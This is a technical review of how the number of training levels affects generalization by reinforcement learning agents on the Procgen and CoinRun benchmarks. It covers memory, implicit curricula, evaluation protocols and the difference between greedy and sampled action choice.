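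Memory gives the agent another way to recognize a maze. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) hid the walls and the goal in Procgen's Maze, so that the agent could see only its own position. They trained an agent with a recurrent network on 128 of these mazes. It solved 85% of the training mazes, but its success on new mazes never rose above that of random play. Hiding the layout did not prevent memorization, because the agent could discover walls by bumping into them and work out from its own movements which training maze it was in.

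The same study found evidence that memory can hurt performance even when an agent doesn't need it. Adding a recurrent unit to agents trained to reach the goal on 200 levels worsened their results in Procgen's Maze, where the whole maze is normally visible, and in Jumper, another Procgen game, but not in Miner. Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar effect in CoinRun when they replaced the painted speed squares with either a recurrent network or several recent images at once. The results followed the same pattern, but the agents generalized less well.

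Memory does not always lead to overfitting, however. Zisselman and colleagues also trained agents with recurrent networks to visit as much of each maze as possible instead of reaching the goal. With 200 training levels, their exploration score was only 1.7% lower on new mazes than on training mazes. For agents trained without memory to reach the goal, the gap was 38.8%. Exploration works in any maze, and 200 levels were enough to learn it. This suggests that the number of levels needed depends less on the maze generator than on what the reward encourages the agent to learn.

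The small window is less clearly to blame. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) argues that a narrow view can make a general method easier to find. In Karel, a grid world where a robot carries out tasks, an agent that perceives only the cells around it can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which is harder to learn with the whole grid in view. But the LSTM agents in that study often failed to solve even small mazes, so they benefited little from the narrow view.

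RandomMazes differs from CoinRun in its task, view and network, so comparing the two cannot separate the effects of these factors. That would require testing agents that see the whole maze, and agents with other kinds of memory, on the same mazes. The researchers ruled out one possible cause of the overfitting, the 64 by 64 pixel images, which are larger than a maze of plain cells needs. Agents that received smaller images overfitted about as much.

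For future work, Cobbe and colleagues proposed studying how the number of levels needed depends on a game's complexity and whether other recurrent networks would generalize better. Procgen, which they built next, was better suited to the first question, because they designed its standard games to require as little memory as possible and left tests of memory to special variants of several games.

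## How the curves differ across the sixteen Procgen games

CoinRun and RandomMazes needed very different numbers of training levels, and two games are too few to tell which result is more typical. With Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues could measure the curve in sixteen games while keeping the algorithm, network and training budget the same.

Cobbe et al. trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, in hard mode, for 200M timesteps. They ran every condition four times and tested the agents on the full distribution of levels. Agents get an average of 2 million timesteps per level with 100 levels but only 2,000 with 100,000, so the largest training sets come fairly close to an unlimited supply of levels.

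A single run takes about 24 GPU-hours, so testing one more training set size on all sixteen games, with four runs per game, takes roughly 1,500 GPU-hours. This is probably why most later studies test only one training set size.

Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, training scores also rose once the training set was large enough. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that agents needed 500 to 1,000 levels before they could generalize to new ones.

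### Early, late and deceptively small gaps

Cobbe and colleagues published the curves as plots without a table of values, so scores read from them are approximate.

In BossFight, the player controls a small starship that has to dodge a large one's attacks and destroy it. In the plots that Cobbe and colleagues released in December 2019, all training and test scores for this game lie between about 9 and 11 at every training set size. The maximum is 13, and a policy that cannot see the screen scores 0.5. The gap between training and test scores was therefore at most 2 or 3 points even with 100 training levels. Agents trained on that few already played new levels well, which does not fit OpenAI's statement that all the games need 500 to 1,000 levels.

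Ninja and Climber are at the other extreme. In both games the player jumps between platforms, trying to reach a mushroom in Ninja and collect stars in Climber. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) redrew the two curves from the Procgen data and concluded that minimizing the gap takes more than 10,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues had written "as many as 10,000" about the same experiment. The figures probably differ because neither group specified how small a gap counts as closed.

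Poor play can hide a gap between training and test scores, as in CaveFlyer, where the player steers a starship through caves, and Plunder, where the player fires cannonballs at enemy ships. With 500 training levels, neither score got much above 4 out of a possible 13.4 in CaveFlyer, or 7 out of 30 in Plunder. PPO could do much better in both games, since it scored about 10 in CaveFlyer and 20 in Plunder with other training set sizes.

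Longer training can expose a gap of this kind. In Heist, the player collects keys in a maze to open the locks that protect a gem. After the short run of 8M timesteps, Keshari's PPO agents averaged 2.88 on new levels, which is within the margin of error of the 3.15 for random play. Training for 25M timesteps widened the gap because what the agents learned did not transfer to new levels. Their return on the training levels rose to 6.94, well above the 3.54 for random play there, but their return on new levels did not improve.

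### All sixteen games at 500 levels

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) give exact scores for every game at one training set size, 500 hard-mode levels. They trained two kinds of agent for 30M timesteps. The first, MuZero, learns a model of the game and uses it to search through possible moves before acting. The second uses the same network with Q-learning instead of search. It estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate.

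The table gives normalized returns, with the games ordered by MuZero's gap. The second column lists the main things each generator varies, according to Cobbe and colleagues.

| Game | What the generator varies | MuZero: training | MuZero: new levels | MuZero: gap | Q-learning: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Maze layout and size | 0.58 | −0.25 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Jumper | Layout of an open world, spikes | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
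| CoinRun | Platform sections, crates, obstacles | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Heist | Maze layout, locks and keys | 0.13 | −0.17 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Climber | Platforms, stars, monsters | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Miner | Positions of boulders, diamonds and exit | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Plunder | Ship types, timing and positions | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| StarPilot | Timing and types of enemies | 1.19 | 0.98 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
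| BigFish | Timing and positions of fish | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| CaveFlyer | Cave layout, enemies, targets | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Ninja | Platforms, bombs | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Leaper | Number of lanes, timing of cars and logs | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| Chaser | Maze layout, enemies' starting points | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| FruitBot | Barriers, fruit and other objects | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.02 | −0.13 |
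| Dodgeball | Room layout, enemies | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| BossFight | Boss's health and attacks, meteors | 0.91 | 0.92 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

MuZero's scores are medians of five runs, and the Q-learning agents' are medians of three. Some Q-learning agents scored at least 0.10 higher on new levels than on their training levels, so differences of that size between games are not reliable.

BossFight and Dodgeball have almost no gap between training and new levels because MuZero plays both games well on new levels. Chaser and FruitBot also have almost no gap, but MuZero plays both badly. In Maze, MuZero found the cheese in about 75% of training mazes but only about 25% of new ones (a normalized return of −0.25). A policy that cannot see the screen finds it in about 40%.

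A game's place in this table depends on the agent as well as the generator. Anand and colleagues also trained MuZero with a contrastive loss, an extra objective that teaches the network to recognize which later image follows from the current one and the actions taken. In Chaser, this raised the score from 0.28 to 0.89 on training levels and from 0.24 to 0.89 on new ones, so 500 levels were enough for an agent that could learn the game to generalize. In Plunder, the scores rose to 0.97 on training levels and 0.94 on new ones. The gap between training and new levels fell from 0.43 to 0.11 in Jumper and from 0.30 to 0.09 in Climber. Only Maze, CoinRun and Heist still had gaps above 0.25.

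### What the generators vary

The five games at the top of the table all require the agent to find or time a route through a layout that changes from level to level. In several games near the bottom, the agent mostly reacts to whatever is nearby. A single BossFight level contains many attacks to dodge, so 500 levels provide thousands of examples of the same skill, whereas each Maze level provides only one layout and one piece of cheese. This could explain why layout games need more levels, but it is conjecture because none of these experiments changed one part of a generator while holding the rest fixed.

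Some games with similar generators have different generalization gaps. Chaser's generator uses the same maze algorithm as Maze's, but the contrastive agent had no gap in Chaser. Chaser's generator also removes the dead ends, and the orbs that the player collects fill the level, so perhaps an agent can do well without planning a route. The generators for Ninja and Climber both add one reachable platform after another, but MuZero's gap was twice as large in Climber as in Ninja.

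BigFish is also a problem for the idea. It has no layout to learn, and its generator varies little besides when and where fish appear. But its scores in the PPO sweep ranged from near 0 to about 20, so the number of levels evidently mattered a great deal.

The effect of artwork is even harder to assess. The generators choose the backgrounds and the look of objects in all sixteen games, and Cobbe and colleagues say that some games draw on a more varied pool of images than others. They do not list the pool sizes, so readers cannot check from the paper whether games with more artwork need more levels.

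Andres and colleagues compared Ninja and Climber with four tasks from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds in which the agent opens doors and moves objects. About 1,000 levels were enough to close the generalization gap in MiniGrid, and they attribute the higher number needed in Ninja and Climber to the greater variability of Procgen levels. But the MiniGrid agents also saw a list of nearby objects instead of an image, and were trained with a different algorithm for 10M to 20M timesteps. Any of these could explain part of the tenfold difference in the number of levels.

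### CoinRun without the speed display

Procgen's CoinRun leaves out the painted squares that showed the character's speed in the original, and Cobbe and colleagues say this makes the game significantly harder.

The standard Procgen agent sees one image at a time and has no memory, so two identical images can require different actions. A running character at the edge of a chasm may clear it with a jump, while one that has just started moving may fall in. The agent must use the same action probabilities in both cases.

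The lack of a speed display may hurt more on new levels than on familiar ones. An agent that has played a level thousands of times tends to reach each spot at the same speed, so it could infer its speed from the scenery, which it can't do on a new level. This is a guess, since Cobbe and colleagues do not report a run of the new version with the speed display restored.

Across the suite, agents given the last four images or an LSTM had broadly similar results to the standard agent in most games. Access to past images also did not remove the gap for MuZero, which receives the last 15 images and can in principle work out the speed from them. It reached the coin on about 99% of its 500 training levels and 82% of new ones.

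The thresholds from the original CoinRun therefore do not apply to Procgen's version. IMPALA-CNN needed at most 4,000 levels to get its gap below 2 points in the original, but it may need a different number in Procgen's version.

### A fixed sequence of levels

Many Atari games present the same levels in the same order every time. To see what an agent learns under those conditions, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on a fixed sequence of levels in each Procgen game. They used easy mode to make training more tractable. Every episode began on the first level. An agent that completed a level moved on to the next, and any failure ended the episode.

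The sequence of levels had no fixed end, but Cobbe and colleagues report that agents rarely got past the 20th level in any game. Their plots suggest large differences between games. In Heist, the training return peaked at about 30, or three gems at 10 points each. In CoinRun, it reached about 1,200, which would take around 120 coins, so agents seem to have gone well past the 20th level there.

The researchers then tested the agents on levels in random order. Agents that had become competent on the early training levels had learned almost nothing that worked on other levels. Someone who saw only the training curves would have concluded that the agents were steadily improving at the game.

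This result fits the left end of the generalization curves. An agent that never gets past level 20 trains on at most 20 levels, a fifth of the smallest training set in the sweep. It also practises those levels very unevenly, because every episode includes the first level and few include the 20th. In the main sweep, each episode started on a random level from the training set, so agents could fail one level and still see the others.

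### Sweeps with other algorithms

Anand and colleagues also trained MuZero on 10, 100, 500 or unlimited levels. The table gives the mean normalized return over all sixteen games, with and without the contrastive loss.

| Training levels | MuZero: training | MuZero: new levels | Gap | With contrastive loss: training | With contrastive loss: new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
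| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

MuZero's training score hardly changed, so its gap closed almost entirely through better play on new levels. The contrastive loss made little difference with 10 levels, but with 100 it raised the test score substantially, close to what plain MuZero achieved with 500. However, the results for 10 and 100 levels come from single runs. The experiment also didn't test any number of levels between 500 and unlimited, so it is unclear whether MuZero needs 10,000 levels to close the gap, as PPO did in some games.

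The same study quotes PPO scores of 0.41 on training levels and 0.22 on new ones, after 200M timesteps on 500 levels. PPO's gap of 0.19 is slightly smaller than MuZero's 0.22, but MuZero scored more than twice as high on new levels with less than a sixth of the training.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) varied the number of levels only in Maze. With few training levels, PPO did worse than a policy that moves at random, much as MuZero did worse in Maze than a policy that cannot see. This is possibly because an agent that strongly prefers a wrong move can keep walking into the same wall, while random moves eventually reach the cheese in a small maze. Keshari suggested a similar mechanism for agents that always take their most probable action, but did not isolate it. The 2021 study's method, LEEP, avoided the problem and generally had a smaller gap than PPO. It trains four linked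 policies and penalizes each for departing from a combination of all four.

There is less evidence about deep Q-networks, which use a neural network for Q-learning. In a 2022 workshop paper, *A Study of Off-Policy Learning in Environments with Procedural Content Generation*, Ehrenberg, Kirk and colleagues tested them on Procgen and found that some popular improvements from Atari did not carry over. They studied additions to the algorithm, not the number of levels. Similarly, Cobbe and colleagues found that Rainbow learned almost nothing with its default settings. They got it to work by averaging updates from eight parallel copies, but compared it with PPO only on the full distribution of levels. More recently, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* used only one training set size, 200 levels in easy mode.

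Work on language models has extended the idea from levels to whole tasks. *RLVE* (2025) trained four language models on collections of environments, which are programs that generate problems and check the answers. Models trained on larger collections consistently did better on 50 held-out environments. Each environment can generate unlimited problems, so the size of a collection is closer to the number of games than to the number of training levels. *RLVE* cites the Procgen paper as an earlier example of the same effect, but the Procgen sweep trained a separate agent for each game and varied only the number of levels.

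## Why training scores can rise as levels are added

Larger training sets are usually harder for a neural network to fit. A network that can memorize 100 labelled images will make mistakes on a million, so as the training set grows, its training score tends to fall while its test score rises. The smaller network in the original CoinRun followed this pattern up to 8,000 levels. But in many Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues found that training scores rose once the number of training levels passed a certain threshold.

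With a perfect training algorithm, this could not happen. Take any N + 1 levels and leave out each one in turn, which gives N + 1 smaller sets of N levels. The best policy for the full set has a mean return equal to the average of its means on the smaller sets, and on each smaller set some policy does at least as well. So if B(N) is the best possible training score, averaged over random training sets of N levels, then

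B(N + 1) ≤ B(N)

The best possible training score cannot rise as the number of training levels grows. So if actual training scores rise, agents trained on fewer levels must have ended up further below their best possible score.

### CoinRun-Platforms

The clearest example is CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game that Cobbe and colleagues also tested in the CoinRun study. Several coins are scattered across platforms in a large level, and the agent has to explore, sometimes retracing its steps, while avoiding moving monsters. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting them all earns another 9. The episode ends when the agent has every coin, dies or reaches 1,000 timesteps.

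The agents used IMPALA-CNN with an LSTM and trained for 2 billion timesteps, about eight times as long as in CoinRun. The table gives mean returns over three runs.

| Training levels | Training | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.04 | 2.22 | 11.82 |
| 400 | 12.16 | 5.74 | 6.42 |
| 1,600 | 10.36 | 8.91 | 1.45 |
| 6,400 | 11.71 | 11.38 | 0.33 |
| 25,600 | 12.23 | 12.21 | 0.02 |
| 102,400 | 13.84 | 13.75 | 0.09 |
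| 409,600 | 15.15 | 15.18 | −0.03 |
| Unlimited | 15.96 | 15.89 | 0.07 |

The training score fell by 3.7 points as the number of levels grew from 100 to 1,600, as it would in supervised learning. It then rose by 5.6 points as more levels were added. The standard deviation across runs was about 1 point at most, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

The rise in training scores is more surprising because agents with more levels had less practice on each one. Agents with 1,600 levels had 1.25M timesteps per level, enough for at least 1,250 attempts. Agents with 409,600 levels had about 4,900 timesteps per level, which could mean as few as five attempts, yet they scored 4.8 points higher on their training levels.

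### An implicit curriculum

Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in training scores to an implicit curriculum. As in CoinRun, agents can learn from easy levels before they can finish hard ones, even though nobody puts the levels in order.

An untrained agent moves nearly at random, so it mostly collects coins close to the start. PPO then raises the probability of the moves that led to those coins. An agent that has learned how to jump onto platforms in general can now reach coins in harder levels and learn more from them, while one that has only memorized the moves for a few easy levels gets no better at the hard ones.

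Adding levels doesn't make the agent play easy levels more often, because their expected share of the training set is the same at every N. A small set could lack some useful intermediate kind of level. If that kind makes up 1% of what the generator produces, a set of N levels has none with probability 0.99^N, which is 37% for 100 levels but about one in ten million for 1,600. Yet the training score was lowest at 1,600 levels and kept rising well beyond that, so unless the crucial levels are extremely rare, adding levels must change what the agent learns from the easy ones. This fits Cobbe and colleagues' explanation that agents trained on more levels are more likely to learn skills that carry over from one training level to another.

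The same reasoning could explain the dip, though Cobbe and colleagues did not test this. An agent can do well on a training level by memorizing it or by using skills it learned on other levels. As N grows, memorizing gets harder and general skills improve. With 1,600 levels, the agents may have had too many to memorize and too few to learn good general skills.

### Single hard levels

The Procgen paper provides some support for the curriculum explanation. Cobbe and colleagues picked one very hard level in each of eight games (CoinRun, CaveFlyer, Leaper, Jumper, Maze, Heist, Climber and Ninja) and trained PPO on that level alone. After 200M timesteps, the mean return was 0 in all eight games.

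Random play almost never reaches a reward on these levels. If no episode earns a reward, the network learns to predict none, the advantages are all close to zero, and PPO has no successful moves to reinforce. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that more diverse levels can make exploration less of a bottleneck. But they chose these levels for their difficulty and did not measure generalization in this setting. The result shows that PPO fails when trained on a hard level alone. It does not show that adding other levels would fix the problem.

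*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) trained PPO agents on the hard levels from CoinRun, CaveFlyer, Jumper and Climber without adding any other levels. The agents received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states and trained for 64M timesteps. The paper's methods did very well in nine of the ten games tested, six of which were Atari games. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding a reward.

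Training on many levels does not guarantee that an agent will find a solution. Andres and colleagues used 10,000 training levels in MiniGrid tasks that give no reward until the agent completes them. Training the network to copy as few as two recorded solutions could enable an agent that otherwise learned nothing to learn an optimal policy. Justesen and colleagues' Frogs agents never won when they trained on an unlimited supply of the hardest levels. Extra levels help with exploration only if some of them are easy enough for an agent to start learning.

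### Why supervised learning is different

In supervised learning, the training data include the right answer even when the network is nowhere near it. A reinforcement learning agent has to come across the right actions itself. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked out what this does to learning speed in a simple task with several situations, each of which has one correct action. Let J be the probability that the agent picks the correct action in a given situation. The learning signal for that situation is proportional to

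J × (1 − J) in reinforcement learning

1 − J in supervised learning

When the success rate J is 0.01, the supervised signal is 100 times as strong as the reinforcement learning signal, and when J is 0, reinforcement learning has no signal. PPO is more complicated than the algorithm in this analysis, but it also learns from its own play. Skills learned on easy levels could therefore matter a great deal, even if they raise the success rate on a hard level only from almost zero to a few percent.

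However, the same theory suggests that adding levels might hurt, because all the situations share one network and a change that improves play in one can worsen it in another. Schaul and colleagues measure this interference by the cosine of the angle between the two situations' gradients, which are the directions in which training on each would move the network's weights. The situations help each other when the value is positive and conflict when it is negative. In their worked example with two situations, the value is always −0.5. The agent tends to master one situation while the other stalls, then spends a long time on a plateau before it improves again. With eight situations, each plateau takes exponentially longer to get past than the one before.

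A mixture of easy and hard tasks does not always make a useful curriculum. *POPE* (2026) found interference when a language model was trained on easy and hard problems together, and the strategies the model learned on the easy ones did not guide its learning on the hard ones. Training a language model is very different from training an agent to play platform games, but the curriculum explanation requires that easy and hard levels mostly help each other. Researchers could check this by measuring the cosine similarity between the gradients from easy and hard levels during training.

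### Changing the mix of difficulties

The most direct evidence comes from Tan, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit*. They modified Procgen to control more than 100 settings that the seed normally determines, such as the number of platforms or the size of a maze. They then trained PPO agents for 25M timesteps on nine games in easy mode, with an unlimited supply of levels and no control over their order.

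The agents still learned easy types of level before hard ones. In Ninja, they scored well on short levels with small gaps early in training, but on long levels with wide gaps only much later. The training loss, a rough measure of how much the network still has to correct, was highest on moderately difficult levels, and this peak moved towards harder levels as the agents improved. However, the agents spent most of their playing time in Ninja on hard levels for much of training, because episode length depends on the type of level. They learned little from those levels early on. Games with a larger mismatch between playing time and training loss also tended to gain more from *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), a method that chooses which levels to train on.

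This shows that an easy-to-hard sequence occurs, but not that the agents need it. Tan and colleagues therefore removed easy, medium or hard types of level from training. Some removals stalled learning in CoinRun, Heist and Ninja. Others improved overall performance in Climber, CoinRun and Heist, perhaps because the removed levels had been too hard for the agents to learn much from.

The researchers also tried adding types of level in Leaper, where the player crosses roads and then a river. The easy-mode game has only four types, with equal numbers of road and river lanes, from zero to three of each. After 25M timesteps, the training loss had still not concentrated on the levels with three of each. When they added six combinations in between, such as levels with more road lanes than river lanes, the loss began to shift towards the hardest type after about 2M timesteps. Using all 16 combinations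 also sped up learning, but by less.

All three versions of Leaper had unlimited levels, so the faster learning came from the mix of difficulties, not from a larger N. This is good evidence that easier levels help agents learn harder ones, but it does not show that this effect causes training scores to rise with N. Tan and colleagues left the connection between the curriculum and the number of contexts (their term for combinations of settings) to future work.

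Other experiments suggest that hard tasks alone are a poor training set. In *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), training only on hard tasks consistently failed in both environments tested, while sampling uniformly from all tasks was a strong baseline. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) trained agents on a sequence of up to six increasingly complex environments. Agents trained on the last three or more succeeded every time in the hardest one, but agents trained on only the last two never succeeded in it. Liu and Chen's *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a training method on the assumption that mastering one environment makes the next one quick to learn.

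### Other explanations

The CoinRun-Platforms agents had not finished training. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents with unlimited levels kept improving until about 6 billion timesteps, when their mean return reached 20. They do not report equally long runs with fixed training sets, so the agents with 1,600 levels may have been learning slowly rather than stuck. This is consistent with the curriculum explanation, since something must still explain why agents learn faster with more levels. Training every group until its score stopped rising would show whether more levels raise the final training score or only let agents reach the same score sooner.

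A few hard levels on which agents never find a reward could also hold the training score down. Such levels should make up about the same share of small and large training sets, so they can help explain a rise only if the added levels help agents solve some of them. To test this, researchers could put one of Procgen's eight hard levels into larger and larger training sets while keeping the number of attempts at it constant. If the curriculum explanation is right, agents should start to solve it once they have enough other levels to learn from.

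A third possibility is plasticity loss, where a network gets worse at learning new things as it trains. An agent with few levels might master the easy ones and then be unable to learn the rest. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested PPO in a grid world and in CoinRun, adding or substituting 100 levels each training round. In the grid world, when they replaced the old levels with new ones from the same generator, networks kept from the previous round did worse than networks trained from scratch. When they kept the old levels and added new ones, earlier training helped somewhat on the training levels, but the networks still generalized worse than those trained from scratch.

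Juliani and Ash expected training scores to fall as levels accumulated, even with an optimal learning algorithm. Their experiment cannot explain the rise in CoinRun-Platforms, because their agents got more training along with more levels, whereas Cobbe and colleagues gave every agent the same training budget and kept its training set fixed. But Juliani and Ash also found methods that reduce plasticity loss, such as penalizing weights for moving far from their starting values. If applying these methods to agents with 1,600 levels raised their training scores to match those of agents with unlimited levels, plasticity loss would be the better explanation.

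### When both scores rise

The generalization gap can barely change even when the training and test scores both improve substantially. When the number of training levels in CoinRun-Platforms increased from 1,600 to 6,400, the training score rose by 1.4 points and the test score by 2.5, which narrowed the gap by 1.1. When it increased from 6,400 to an unlimited supply, both scores rose by more than 4 points, but the gap shrank by less than 0.3, a smaller change than the variation between runs.

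A researcher who looked only at the generalization gap might stop at 6,400 training levels, where the gap is already close to zero. But with the same amount of training, the agents' mean return on new levels was 11.4 with 6,400 training levels and 15.9 with unlimited levels. Three times as much training on unlimited levels raised it to about 20.

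## The 200-level and 500-level protocols and what their gap measures

A full sweep takes so much compute that most Procgen studies train agents on a single number of levels. Cobbe and colleagues recommended one number for each difficulty mode.

| | Easy mode | Hard mode |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 200 | 500 |
| Training length | 25M timesteps | 200M timesteps |
| One run of one game | about 3 GPU-hours | about 24 GPU-hours |
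| Three runs of all sixteen games | about 144 GPU-hours | about 1,150 GPU-hours |

Both protocols test agents zero-shot on the full distribution of levels. Cobbe and colleagues defined a separate test of sample efficiency, in which agents train on unlimited levels.

### Why 200 and 500 levels

Easy mode is mainly for researchers with limited computing power, as it cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of about eight. *Prioritized Level Replay*, an early paper to use the 200-level protocol, found that 25M timesteps were enough to reveal differences in generalization between its methods and the baselines.

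Cobbe and colleagues admit that the 200M timesteps in hard mode are arbitrary. The figure matches the usual number for Atari games and keeps a run to about a day on one GPU. They do not formally limit training time in the generalization test, so researchers could train agents for longer and still follow the protocol.

The choice of 500 levels has a better justification than the choice of 200, because agents in the Procgen sweep began to generalize at close to 500. Methods are easier to tell apart there, since almost any agent trained on 10 levels fails on new ones, and most agents trained on 100,000 have little gap left between training and test performance. But 500 isn't near that point in every game. For PPO in BossFight, 100 levels were plenty, while for MuZero in Maze, 500 were far too few.

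### What one training set size hides

A large gap after training on 200 levels doesn't show whether closing it would take 300 more levels or 30,000. It also doesn't show whether a method helps the agent learn more from a few levels or makes it play better however many levels it trains on.

The ranking of two methods can depend on the number of training levels, N. In an invented example using normalized returns, method P restricts the network heavily, which prevents memorization but also limits how well the agent can play. Method Q leaves the network unrestricted.

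| Training levels | P: training | P: new levels | Q: training | Q: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 20,000 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Under the 200-level protocol, P appears to generalize better, scoring 0.50 to Q's 0.40. But Q leads by 0.08 at 2,000 training levels and by 0.20 at 20,000. If the scores change linearly with the logarithm of N, the two methods score equally at about 700 training levels. The generalization gap would not show this reversal, because P has the smaller gap in every row.

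*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, by Mohanty, Poonganam and colleagues, describes a similar case, a competition with 545 participants at the 2020 NeurIPS machine learning conference. The ten finalists submitted training code, which the organizers ran on the sixteen public games and four that the entrants had never seen. In one track the agents trained on 200 levels of each game, in the other on unlimited levels. Both tracks allowed only 8M timesteps, about a third of the number recommended for easy mode, and two hours on one GPU. In the 200-level track, the organizers tested each agent on 1,000 randomly chosen levels.

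The table gives mean normalized returns for three of the finalists and for the organizers' PPO baseline, with ranks in brackets.

| Entrant | 200 training levels | Unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|
| TRI | 0.608 (1st) | 0.768 (1st) |
| MSRL | 0.529 (2nd) | 0.670 (7th) |
| João Schapke | 0.445 (8th) | 0.734 (2nd) |
| PPO baseline | 0.200 (11th) | 0.370 (11th) |

MSRL beat Schapke by 0.084 with 200 levels and lost by 0.064 with unlimited levels. This reversal may not be due only to the number of levels, because finalists could submit different code for each track. Each score was also the best of three trials, not the average, so luck may have played a part. Still, the 200-level results alone would place Schapke near the bottom of the finalists.

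### Comparing both scores with random play

Even at a fixed N, a gap means little without some idea of how well the agent plays. In September 2026, Keshari proposed comparing both scores with those of a random player on the same levels.

Keshari trained 48 PPO agents, with three runs of each of two networks in eight games (StarPilot, FruitBot, BigFish, CoinRun, Miner, Dodgeball, BossFight and Heist). One network was IMPALA-CNN, and the other was a variant that combines image features at three scales. Each agent trained on 200 easy-mode levels of one game for 8M timesteps, then played 384 episodes on the training levels and 384 on a fixed set of 100 held-out levels. A random player, which chose each of the 15 actions with equal probability, also played the same sets of levels, a measurement that takes only minutes.

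Procgen's normalization includes a reference score, R_min, but it is one constant per game, so it cancels out of the gap. Keshari measured random play separately on the training and held-out levels, which can show whether one set is easier.

Keshari also tested each agent with two ways of choosing actions. A "sampled" agent picks actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, as in training. A "greedy" agent always takes the most probable action. The table gives mean returns for two of the games.

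| Game and levels | Sampled | Greedy | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heist, training levels | 4.42 | 1.16 | 3.54 |
| Heist, held-out levels | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.15 |
| Heist, gap | 1.54 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Miner, training levels | 7.48 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Miner, held-out levels | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Miner, gap | 1.55 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

With sampled actions, the gaps in the two games are almost identical, but they mean very different things.

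### Heist: a gap with nothing to transfer

Heist gives 10 points for the gem and nothing otherwise, so with a mean return of 2.88, the agents got the gem on about 29% of held-out levels. Agents acting at random got it on about 32%. The difference is within the margin of error, so there is no evidence that anything the trained agents learned helped them on new levels.

The agents had not learned much on the training levels either. Their return there was 0.88 points above random play, which is not statistically significant once Keshari corrects for testing eight games. The gap of 1.54 is highly significant, with a 95% interval from 1.26 to 1.82. It is much more certain partly because each agent is compared with itself, so differences in skill between agents cancel out.

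Part of the gap may not come from learning. Random play also scored 0.39 points higher on the training levels than on the held-out levels, about a quarter of the agents' gap. The standard error of that difference is about 0.34, so it could be due to chance. Subtracting the random-play difference from the agents' gap leaves 1.15 points, because the agents scored 0.88 above random play on the training levels and 0.27 below it on the held-out levels.

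The agents here had barely any skill to begin with, so the gap cannot be interpreted in the usual way, as a partial loss of skill on new levels.

### Miner: one agent, two scores

In Miner, the player digs through dirt to collect diamonds while avoiding falling boulders. The sampled agents scored 6.24 points above random play on the training levels and 4.76 above it on held-out levels, so they kept about three quarters of their advantage. The gap of 1.55 in this game therefore reflects a partial loss of skill.

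With greedy actions, however, the same agents scored 0.60 on the same levels, about half the score of random play, and all six runs did worse than random play. A researcher who tested only greedy actions would conclude that training had made the agents worse than chance. The gap also fell from 1.55 to 0.61, which would wrongly suggest better generalization.

A likely reason is that greedy agents keep repeating a failed move, as PPO may have done in Maze. Gamma, a team in the 2020 competition, found that its greedy agents got stuck in one place this way, while its agents that sampled their actions died early because they acted too randomly. Mohanty and colleagues report that the team scored better in every game by continuing to sample but making the likelier actions even more likely.

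Keshari tested another explanation, that a move's probability is split among equivalent actions. Procgen gives every game the same 15 actions, but in Miner they have only five distinct effects, and three of the actions move the player left. If each of those three has a probability of 0.14 and the "up" action has 0.20, a greedy agent goes up even though the total probability of moving left is 0.42. Keshari therefore added together the probabilities of equivalent actions before picking the most probable move. This changed the agents' choices on 38% of steps in Miner, but their score was 0.47, no better than before. Split probabilities are therefore probably not the main cause, although the test did not merge actions that are equivalent only in certain situations.

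Greedy actions sometimes score higher. In FruitBot, they raised the average return on held-out levels from 22.89 to 25.79 and improved it in all six runs. No fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other, so results from two papers may not be comparable if their agents choose actions differently.

### The other six games

On held-out levels, the sampled agents clearly beat random play in five of the eight games: StarPilot, FruitBot, CoinRun, Miner and Dodgeball. The results for BigFish and BossFight were inconclusive, partly because the two networks performed very differently.

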